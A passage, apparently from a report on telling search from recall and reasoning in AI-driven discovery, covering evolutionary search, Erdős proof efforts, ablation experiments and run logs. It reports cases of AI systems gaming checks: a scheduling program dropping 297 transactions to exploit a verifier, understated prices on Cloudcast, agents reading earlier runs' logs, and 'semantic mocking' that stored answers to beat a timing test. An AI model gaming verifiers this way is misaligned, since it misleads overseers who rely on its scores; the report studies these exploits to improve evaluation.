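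With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and sampling did slightly better in one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where small edits to a good arrangement keep improving it.

Measuring the budget in tokens instead of candidates changed the results less than one might expect from the sixfold difference in tokens per candidate. Evolution's average lead fell only from 9% to 7%, and 11 of its 15 leads were already within 5% when the team counted candidates. By then, additional samples helped little. On circle packing, the last doubling of the number of samples improved the result by less than 0.01%. The comparison ended when the team ran out of samples to compare with evolution, which was still improving, so its advantage may be greater at larger budgets.

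Evolution's advantage over sampling also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three computer-systems tasks, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast, where the two had been about level in the earlier comparison. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular discovery needed an elaborate search therefore has to test the model that made it.

### The schedule that left out 297 transactions

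Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, the largest advantage for evolution was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored about five times as much as independent sampling. The task is to put database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. Each test has three workloads of 100 transactions, and the score is

1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

A program that scheduled all 300 transactions in a total time of 227 would score 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program had a total time of only 46 and scored 21,277 because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 297. Oved and colleagues explain that the verifier checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

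The team reran the best programs and accepted only schedules with all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's lead fell from 406% to 2%. OpenEvolve had a less obvious version of the exploit, which completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. OpenEvolve's lead fell from 14% to 2%. Cloudcast had a different flaw. Its simulator calculated costs from prices the program submitted, so a program could score well by understating them.

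Such exploits are rare, but selecting the highest-scoring result tends to favor them. Only 3 of 120 evolutionary runs on the scheduling task ended with a schedule that failed the check, but keeping the highest-scoring schedule across all runs would have meant choosing one of those 3. Evolution also copies an exploit once it appears, because the candidate with the highest score becomes the starting point for later ones. In the worst run, more than a third of candidates had the exploit's score.

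The exploit appeared early and used few tokens, so a small search budget isn't enough to show that an agent understood the task. The model may have noticed the hole in the verifier, or it may have written a faulty program that happened to score well, and the score and the budget look the same in both cases.

Selection can mislead even when the verifier has no such flaw. Gideoni and colleagues tested methods that automatically design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions, and found that the chosen procedures did more than 10% worse on new questions. A simple majority vote over several answers lost only about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but the chosen procedures also scored lower in ten more rounds of testing on the original questions, so the search had selected them partly because of lucky results.

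### Revising programs after feedback

Independent sampling works less well when a first draft is rarely good enough. Gideoni and colleagues found that it matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions. Sequential sampling did so in six. Both baselines also needed an extra step to fix errors, because new programs almost never ran on the first try.

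Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of revision in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, with a budget of 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, per problem. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 programming contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. The model received its results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

They compared best-of-N, which never revises a program, with several methods that do. In independent refinement, the model writes a program, sees the test results, and repeats this for six turns before starting again from the problem statement. ShinkaEvolve, which the team adapted to count every token, shows the model several earlier programs at once. The team's own method, FlashEvolve, usually starts new attempts from the best program so far.

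| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

As in the other comparisons, plain sampling and evolution with an archive of programs performed similarly. Refinement beat both. Starting from the best program was not clearly better than starting from the problem statement, so refinement's advantage seems to come from revising a program in response to its own results.

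The finding is less certain outside this benchmark. On 36 other optimisation problems and ten recent contests, FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-N was too small to rule out chance. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the methods scored within 42 points of each other on ALE-Bench.

Xu and colleagues also tested a condition in which the model received only the number of valid cases and the total score as feedback. Normally it received a list of which test cases had failed, along with scores, running times and error messages. Independent refinement completely repaired 52% of partly failing programs on the next turn with full feedback and 36% with reduced feedback.

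This is better evidence of directed reasoning than any of the scores. A proposer that made random changes and relied on the verifier to pick the good ones would do equally well whatever the error messages contained. The model's changes evidently depended on that content. But the reasoning may have been only ordinary debugging, and the drop in the final score was too small to distinguish from chance.

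### Proof search on open problems

In formal mathematics, an agent writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

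Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine successes cover seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For the others, the agent had settled some parts, a variant, or one reading of an unclear question. Thomas Bloom runs the website that collects these problems. Many of those that AI systems solved early on were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

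The search budget should also include the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the whole project cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine results.

The most capable version of AlphaProof Nexus evolves proof outlines, rates them with language models, and has several provers fill in the gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared it with a basic agent in which a model writes a proof, reads Lean's response and tries again. The basic agent replicated the Erdős results but cost more on the hardest problems. According to The Decoder, the researchers credited better language models and feedback from Lean.

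Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested another simple agent with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It keeps working on one proof for as long as the budget allows, and regularly summarises its progress so that it can continue with a shorter context. On five of the Erdős problems, the results were:

| Agent | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
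| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The comparison leaves out a sixth problem, number 125, where the full system did better than both simple agents. All 16 of h1's attempts at it ended because Lean timed out. Most of these results therefore didn't need the elaborate search, but it was useful for one.

A simple baseline can also fail for reasons unrelated to search or reasoning. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 100 university competition problems with a budget of $20 per problem. It solved 69 with a simple agent called h1 and 18 with another simple agent, AxProverBase. AxProverBase rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed checks came from trying to load a library file that didn't exist. Anyone who had compared an elaborate system only with AxProverBase would have greatly overestimated the need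 for the elaborate parts.

Improving the model can matter more than improving the search. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a simple agent with newer models resolved between 22% and 30% of the 492 sequence conjectures, while AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9% at a similar cost. Because the models differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, but the better models made up for the simpler search.

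Repeated attempts at the same open problem show how much luck is involved. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures for their mathematical interest and gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. The team then let GPT-6 Astra try again, with varying budgets and settings. Counting every attempt, the results were:

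| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

The agent solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. If it had the same small chance of solving each problem, its successes would be scattered over many more of them. Selection between attempts contributed nothing on problem 74, because every attempt worked. On problems 548 and 571, a single attempt would probably have failed. The whole project cost over $220,000 and produced five results.

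After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believed that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments. This makes it less likely that the agent was repeating one proof it had seen. It doesn't show how much the agent searched within each attempt, which cost between $47 and $271.

### Whether training adds abilities

Repeated sampling is also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that a verifier accepts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, the original "base" models caught up and often solved more problems.

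An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. Training raises its chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 80% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mainly made the base model's rare successes common. On this view, the search took place during training, as it did for AlphaZero.

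One objection is that a base model can get a correct final answer by accident. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition often used for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even with many attempts. But the paper relied on another language model to judge the reasoning. Lucky guesses also can't explain why Yue and colleagues found similar results in mathematics and programming, since a program has to pass tests.

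Another reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) reports much longer training on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles that the base model never solved in 256 attempts and the trained model solved reliably. This is stronger evidence of a new ability, although a model with a success rate of about 1% could still fail 256 times in a row. Training could have found and reinforced its rare successes.

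Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by using invented operations on strings of letters. They first taught a model the individual operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model also became better at combining more than two, which it had not practised. So at least in this artificial setting, training taught the model something about combining operations, beyond making familiar answers more frequent.

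A model can improve after training without having learned from the rewards. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which some models improved even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on something the model could already do.

The replies show that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but not that it usually does. For a particular discovery, an evaluator could give the base model the same problem thousands of times and compare its success rate with the trained model's. If the base model never succeeds, its true success rate could be zero or too low to measure.

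### Splitting the budget

Success usually rises with the budget, but this alone doesn't distinguish search from reasoning. Suppose one agent makes independent guesses at $1 each, and each guess has a 1% chance of being right. With $100, it succeeds 63% of the time. A second hypothetical agent works out a proof step by step. Its runs vary in cost but never cost less than $20, and 63% finish within $100. Both agents' success rates rise with the budget, and they are the same at $100. Published curves of success against budget, including OpenAI's for the unit distance problem, have the same ambiguity.

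Splitting the money into ten separate $10 runs would distinguish these two agents. The guessing agent still has a 63% chance that at least one run succeeds. The agent that works step by step never succeeds, because $10 is not enough to finish.

Moalla and colleagues' results on the five Erdős problems resemble the second agent's. Including the cost of failures, one long attempt reached an 82.5% success rate for an average of $138, while groups of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. Some early work in an attempt must therefore have helped later on, so the attempt wasn't a series of independent guesses. It could still have been a search, since an evolutionary system also builds on its earlier candidates and would also do worse if its budget were split into very short runs.

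The same team also varied Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking effort before each step. At low effort, it solved 89 of 100 competition problems at an average cost of $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each, with far fewer calls to the verifier. The extra thinking replaced much of the trial and error in Lean, but some of that thinking may have been search within the reasoning trace.

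## Experiments that remove what the agent could recall

An agent that succeeds on a small search budget may have recalled the answer. An evaluator can test this by removing information the agent could recall, or by setting a problem whose answer it can't have seen, and checking whether it still succeeds.

### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

GPT-5 found published papers that solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. According to The Decoder, "open" there meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten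 "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

Olson (2025) wrote in a newspaper column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" answers from the internet as its own. This seems unfair, since the model's useful work was to find papers that an expert had missed. The mistake was in how people described the result. But if GPT-5 had written out the proofs without naming the papers, the mistake could have lasted much longer, because the proofs would have been correct and the best available list would have shown the problems as unsolved.

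AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, including the nine that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported. It can still be hard to tell how much of a solution was new. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results in ways that would count as research if a person did the same. Adamczewski and Bloom write that a controlled benchmark can deal with hidden failures, undisclosed costs and human guidance, but not with contamination.

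### Circuit designs with information removed

*Discovery or Recall?*, an unsigned report on experiments run on a Yale computing cluster, describes an information ablation. The team gave language models a design task, removed information from the prompt in stages, and checked whether the models still found the important structure.

The models designed quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations (gates) on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. ShinkaEvolve, the evolutionary system from the previous section, prompted a model to edit a circuit, trained the new circuit on labelled examples in a simulator, and scored it. Each proposed circuit counts as one generation.

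In one task, the circuit had to classify tic-tac-toe positions by outcome. Each of the nine cells had its own qubit, and a gate could join any three qubits. There are 84 ways to choose three cells, and eight of them are the winning lines. A search that puts its three-qubit gates on those eight has found the structure of the game. The team ran three versions:

- **Open:** the starter file listed the winning lines.
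- **Anonymised:** the prompt never mentioned the game or its lines, and a secret permutation shuffled the qubit numbers.
- **Zero context:** the team also withheld everything about the data, the labels and the scoring formula. The model knew the number of qubits and the permitted gates, and received a score after each attempt.

The shuffling makes recall detectable. On an ordinary board numbered row by row from 0 to 8, cells 0, 1 and 2 form a line. After the shuffle they don't, but cells 1, 3 and 5 do. The lines predict the outcome as well as before, but a model that relies on its memory of the game will put gates in the wrong places. The altered alphabets in analogy tests work the same way.

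| Version | Model | Generations | Gates on winning lines | Diagonals found | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | three models together | 100 | 916 of 916 | 2 of 2 | 78.2% |
| Anonymised | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 35 of 89 | 0 | 65.5% |
| Anonymised | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 0 of 46 | 0 | 65.7% |
| Anonymised | GPT-5.6-sol | 30 | 7 of 95 | 0 | 77.8% |
| Zero context | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 1 of 180 | 0 | 64.2% |
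| Zero context | Claude Sonnet 5 | 80 | 3 of 52 | 0 | 65.0% |
| Zero context | GPT-5.6-sol | 80 | 12 of 18 | 0 | 62.3% |

The team found two errors in the calculation that makes GPT-5.6-sol's 12 hits out of 18 in the zero-context version look like a discovery. The calculation assumes that gates fall on random triples, in which case 8/84, or 9.5%, of them would hit a line, and the chance of 12 or more hits in 18 would be about six in a billion.

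Two-qubit gates could join only neighbouring cells, which affects the chance rate. Of the 22 triples of cells with two such links, six are the rows and columns of the board. A model that picked well-connected qubits, with no information about the game, would therefore hit a line 27.3% of the time (6/22). At this rate, the chance of 12 or more hits rises to about 0.06%.

The other error was to treat the 18 gates as separate choices. In an evolutionary search, each new circuit keeps most of its parent's gates, so one choice can be counted many times. GPT-5.6-sol tried seven different triples, and its 12 hits came from only three of them. At a chance rate of 27.3%, three or more hits in seven happen by luck 29% of the time. One of the three triples, which supplied seven of the 12 hits, is also a diagonal on an ordinary board, so the model may have recalled it. None of the best circuits in the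 zero-context version used a winning line.

In the anonymised version, GPT-5.6-sol guessed at generation 9 that the task was about the lines of a three-by-three board. It then placed eight gates on the lines of an ordinary board over five generations. Only one of those lines was also a line on the shuffled board, and the model abandoned the idea when the scores came back low.

The team treats the two diagonals as the decisive test because it says only the score could reveal them. This isn't quite right for the anonymised version, because its prompt lists the twelve permitted pairs of neighbours. Connecting those pairs gives the shuffled board, including the diagonals. Once GPT-5.6-sol had guessed the game, it could have worked out every line from the prompt, so its failure is stronger evidence of recall without reasoning than the team claims.

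However, GPT-5.6-sol reached 77.8% accuracy in the anonymised version with hardly any gates on the lines, almost the same as the search that had the lines from the start. A model could evidently do well on this task without the structure the team was looking for.

### The missing premise in the graph task

Another task was to classify networks of eight nodes by whether they are connected. Each example was a list of 28 ones and zeros, one for each pair of nodes, showing whether that pair was linked. Renaming the nodes can't change whether a network is connected, so a good circuit should treat all eight qubits alike. The report calls such a circuit exactly equivariant.

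In one version, the team told the model in the prompt and starter file that each of the 28 features belonged to a pair of qubits, but did not mention graphs or symmetry. At generation 33, GPT-5.6-sol noted that eight things form 28 pairs, inferred that the examples were probably graphs, and proposed a symmetric circuit. The score rose from 0.869 to 0.937. The run produced five exactly symmetric circuits and reached 96% test accuracy. When the team removed the information about pairs, three models produced no exactly symmetric circuits in 80 generations each, and the best test accuracy was 90%.

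The drop from five to zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all five circuits came from one run. The two other models found none even with the premise, so one of three runs succeeded with the premise and none of three succeeded without it. If the premise made no difference and one of the six runs was going to succeed, there would be a 50% chance that it was a run with the premise. GPT-5.6-sol's written explanation is better evidence that the premise mattered, because it starts from the 28 features and the pairs.

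The prompts printed in the report also differ by more than the one sentence to which it attributes the whole effect. The stripped prompt left out how the circuit encoded its input, how the system read the output, and what the starting circuit looked like. The runs with the premise lasted between 51 and 78 generations, which contradicts the claim that the versions had identical budgets.

The team first wrote up the symmetric circuit as a genuine discovery. They had searched the prompt and starter file for words such as "symmetry" and "permutation" and found none. The leak was an ordinary comment about encoding in the starter file, which ShinkaEvolve includes in every prompt. An evaluator therefore has to read everything the agent receives and work out what it implies, because a search for words from the answer will miss a premise that implies the answer without using them.

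A third task, classifying the quantum states of a ring of spins, turned out to test nothing because the fixed parts of the system already classified the states perfectly, whatever the circuit. When the team changed the scoring to reward small circuits, one of the best-scoring circuits was empty.

### Unpublished problems

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by using problems whose solutions have never been public. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had a proof for each, usually five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

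In the organisers' own tests, the best public models answered two of the ten questions, and closely related work had already been published for both. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024, although the model proved it differently. On question 10, about solving a large system of equations efficiently, the model's method was faster than that of the question's author, Tamara Kolda. She then searched for the method's main idea and found it in a 2016 paper. A rough sketch of the answer to question 1 had also already been public on Martin Hairer's homepage for some time, and the model cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

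The companies reported higher scores. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives at least five proofs a high chance of being correct. OpenAI disclosed that its staff asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback, sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, and picked the best of several attempts on some problems. The model was still in training that week and solved more of the problems as training continued.

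The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* described this as "rule-breaking human prompting" and said OpenAI hadn't kept clear transcripts. The organisers later wrote that they had enforced no rules in this round. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google's Aletheia agent seemed to solve six problems, one of them disputed, with what Google called "absolutely no human intervention". Nobody outside Google had checked this.

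Choosing the best of four attempts adds at most two bits of information. Suggesting which strategy to retry could add far more, but nobody can estimate how much without a transcript.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems built on public models, with one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. Contributors first tried their problems on several models under an agreement that the companies would keep no data. These trials led the organisers to drop two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. About 30 mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them. Seven problems were each solved by at least one system.

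Richard Schwartz's problem in that round is a good test of recall and transfer. Schwartz had published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His problem asked for a proof of the same bound for a different class of surfaces, made of flat triangles that can stretch. Before the test, he wrote that a system would have to either invent its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it, and translate it to the new setting. Three systems adapted his proof. Some followed it so closely that they reused his labels T, B, D and H, and two of the three never cited his paper.

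This fell between recall and independent discovery. The answer wasn't in print, and the systems had to adapt the earlier proof correctly. But that proof was very close to the one they needed. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew it could do the same fairly quickly, but that it might take years without it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", which is true of the statements but not always of the ideas needed to prove them.

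Another problem shows a failure of retrieval. The task was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted sums of random zeros and ones holds. Its authors considered their main contribution to be the link they noticed to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a partly proved statement about sets of numbers. One system derived a condition that was an instance of this conjecture but didn't recognise it, so it missed a published theorem that would have helped it get further. The referees still judged its other results correct and partly new.

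The strongest sign of original work was one system's solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. Its method differed from the authors' and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems may be further from published work rather than harder.

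By October, AI systems had less trouble with problems far from the existing literature. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, which makes it harder to tell where its ideas came from.

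### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Evaluators can also invent the subject matter. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, such as forces that reverse over time or invisible particles that attract visible ones. In each of up to 16 rounds of experiments, an agent chooses where to put test particles, how fast they move and when to measure them, and receives slightly noisy tracks. It then submits the law as a program, with an explanation in words. The agent passes if the program predicts new tracks accurately and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 against an expert's rubric.

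Claude Opus 4.7 did best of eleven models, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when given five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on one attempt and 36% with five. If Claude had the same 26% chance in every world, it would have passed about 78% of them within five attempts. Instead, its successes were concentrated in half the worlds, and it failed all five attempts in the rest.

The team also ran a version in which the computer placed the test particles at random. Both leading models did worse, so they must have been choosing informative experiments. The open models did about as well with random placements as with their own. The leading models' drop is better evidence of directed reasoning than the pass rates, because recalling a textbook law wouldn't explain why an agent's own experiments helped it more than random ones.

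Wiemann and colleagues then looked for the main cause of each of 50 runs on the eleven public worlds where the submitted law predicted badly:

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments couldn't separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program didn't match the agent's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
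| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the parameter-fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped too early | 3 | 0 |

In the world with invisible particles, no run considered that they might exist. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In another world, GPT-5.5 identified the correct force in four of five runs but failed because its program mishandled a particle that passed straight through the centre. Only the first of these failures was in reasoning about the evidence. The classification of failures is rough because it was made by Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two models under study. The paper's main text attributes the failures to too little experimentation, but the most common cause in its table is the wrong kind of law.

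The altered worlds still leave some room for recall. Some of their laws, such as a force that fades exponentially with distance, are unusual in everyday life but familiar to physicists. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that people designed the worlds and that their physics isn't new. An agent may therefore succeed by testing each exotic force it already knows.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five of the worlds that the agency kept secret. They cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. An agent called Albert proposes hypotheses, picks one to test, runs the experiment with simulated instruments, and repeats this for up to 24 hours. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini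 3.5 Flash, it found two chemistry rules and all the causal ones. Albert found at most three rules in each of the other worlds with either model.

These scores are somewhat generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs, so they are closer to pass@3 than to typical performance. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, add that false rules are not penalized, so an agent that submits three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one that submits only the three true rules.

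Leakage was a problem here too. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts and tried to read the rules from them. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but searching the logs tested retrieval instead of discovery, so they had to isolate the runs from each other.

### Training only on text before a date

None of these methods removes knowledge from the model's weights. A developer could keep a discovery out of the weights by training a model only on text from before a certain date, and then ask the model for a later discovery. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of this test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

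The test is appealing because it removes the answer but leaves most of the premises. By 1911, physicists had special relativity and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had already argued that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. He got from there to the full theory in four years, so a model's failure couldn't be blamed on missing knowledge alone. The choice of year matters a great deal, though, because a model with a 1904 cutoff would have to find special relativity first.

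Leakage would be hard to prevent. A scanned book from 1900 may have a modern introduction, and a catalogue may list a later edition under the first edition's date. Developers usually train a model to answer questions using examples written by modern people or other models. The question can also reveal the answer, since "could gravity be the curvature of spacetime?" contains the central idea of general relativity.

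The model could also fail simply because it is weak, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a current model. The evaluator would need to check that it can solve ordinary physics problems of the period. If the model succeeded, the evaluator would need to check how it did so. If it wrote a million theories and the evaluator kept the one that matched Mercury's orbit, the result would have come from search, even though the date limit excluded recall.

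General relativity is also only one discovery. Researchers could get a success rate instead of a single outcome if they took a series of models with different cut-off dates and tested each on dozens of smaller results from the years after its cut-off.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. An evaluator could use it to remove a theorem from a strong current model, confirm that the model can no longer state or recognise the theorem, and then ask it for a proof using its remaining knowledge. The evaluator should also remove something unrelated from a second copy for comparison, because unlearning can damage a model's general abilities. This method would avoid the shortage of old text, since the model keeps the rest of its modern training.

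The main technical worry is that the model may stop stating a result but keep the information behind it. A little extra training on related material can then bring the result back, and an apparent rediscovery would be recall. To check for this, the evaluator can briefly retrain the model on neighbouring facts that don't imply the result and test whether it can state the result again.

Deciding how much to remove is also difficult. Suppose researchers want to remove the checkerboard puzzle from a model. If they remove only that puzzle, the model may still recall the same argument from a puzzle about tiles on a bathroom floor. But removing every argument that counts colours would also remove the method a mathematician would use.

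### When removal takes away too much

The same objection applies to most ablations, as the graph task shows. In the stripped version, GPT-5.6-sol never saw a network. It received only scores, without being told what the circuit was classifying, so it could not have deduced that the names of the nodes didn't matter. At best, it could have guessed a symmetric circuit and seen the score rise. Its failure shows that the earlier success depended on the premise, but the model may still have reasoned well from that premise when it was given.

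The antenna problem works the same way. An agent needs to know the length of the track to use the counting argument, which starts from the six distances the track allows. This doesn't mean that an agent that knows the length and uses the argument is only pretending to reason.

The ablation does refute the stronger claim that a search discovered a problem's symmetry by itself. If the search no longer finds the symmetry once a sentence implying it is removed, the person who wrote that sentence deserves much of the credit. *Discovery or Recall?* takes roughly this position, concluding that the systems draw conclusions one deductive step beyond a stated premise.

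A fairer version of the graph test would replace the premise with evidence for it. The evaluator could delete the explanation of the 28 features but give the agent a few hundred labelled examples to analyse, from which it could recover the premise. If the agent still failed, the evaluator would have some reason to doubt the agent's ability to find such premises. In another group of runs, the evaluator should instead delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to check whether any change to the prompt lowers the score.

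Success after a removal is easier to interpret than failure. If an agent still finds the symmetric circuit in most runs without the premise, it didn't need to be told the premise. The evaluator then only has to check that the premise didn't reach the agent some other way, and that the agent didn't find the circuit by trying thousands of others first.

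## What logs and reasoning traces show

Repeating a run with less money or less information can cost as much as the original discovery, and it may be impossible if the developer has since replaced the model. An evaluator then has to rely on whatever logs and reasoning traces remain from the first run. When a rerun is possible, these records help the evaluator decide which hint or document to remove.

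### What a complete record contains

To reconstruct how an agent reached a result, an evaluator needs:

- every prompt, including standing instructions, starter files and any documents the agent could open;
- every candidate and its score, including failures and runs that somebody abandoned;
- every tool call, such as a web search or a program the agent ran, with its output;
- the raw reasoning trace, with a note of any point where a summary replaced earlier text;
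- everything people did, including advice, restarts and the choice of which result to publish.

Suggestions that people make in meetings are easy to miss because they never reach the agent's log. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a system that researchers developed with the help of AI agents, and counts how often each proposed the options in their decisions. Agents proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters but only 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope. Most of their proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already set.

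With a full record, the evaluator can find where the decisive idea first appears and count the alternatives that came before it. The evaluator can also check whether results changed the agent's plan and whether later steps used earlier ones. Suppose an agent working on the depot problem tries 400 assignments and then notices that every road joins a hill depot to a coastal one. The count alone suggests search, but the agent may have noticed the pattern by learning from its failures, if its best attempts always left hill depots over. Counts are also harder to interpret when candidates inherit parts from each other, as the repeated gates in the circuit experiments showed.

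Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, took measurements of this kind from logs. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, such as making a program faster or training a better model. They told the agents to save a version after each round of work and to keep an experiment journal, and a verifier scored the saved versions. The table shows how good the first version was compared with the best one in the run, and how much of the remaining room for improvement the agent filled afterwards:

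| Model | First version, as share of best score | Remaining room filled later | Saved versions scored | Builds per saved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.4% | 53.0% | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 46.9% | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% | 16.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached similar average scores, 0.663 and 0.652 out of 1, in different ways. Gemini built its program more than seven times for each version it saved, so some of its trial and error probably took place before the first score, even though its figures look like those of an agent that finds a good solution early and has little left to do. The agent decides when to save a version, so a log that starts with the first saved version leaves out any earlier work.

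The team also tested whether later steps depended on earlier ones. They continued each run from a point near its middle, once with the agent's history intact and once with a fresh agent that received the same program without the notes, code comments or earlier conversation. For six of the seven models, the next version scored higher with the history, by 0.036 (Claude Opus 4.7) to 0.145 (LongCat-2.0). These agents had therefore learned something from their attempts that wasn't in the surviving program. This counts against blind variation, in which earlier attempts matter only through the candidate that survives.

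In another experiment, agents received lessons from a task they had already finished. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds adding a cache, which stores results for reuse, to a program whose inputs rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied a lesson called "semantic mocking". It calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. This raised its best score by 0.620, which would probably look like very successful transfer to someone who saw only the score, but the calculation was no faster.

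### Coding what each step does

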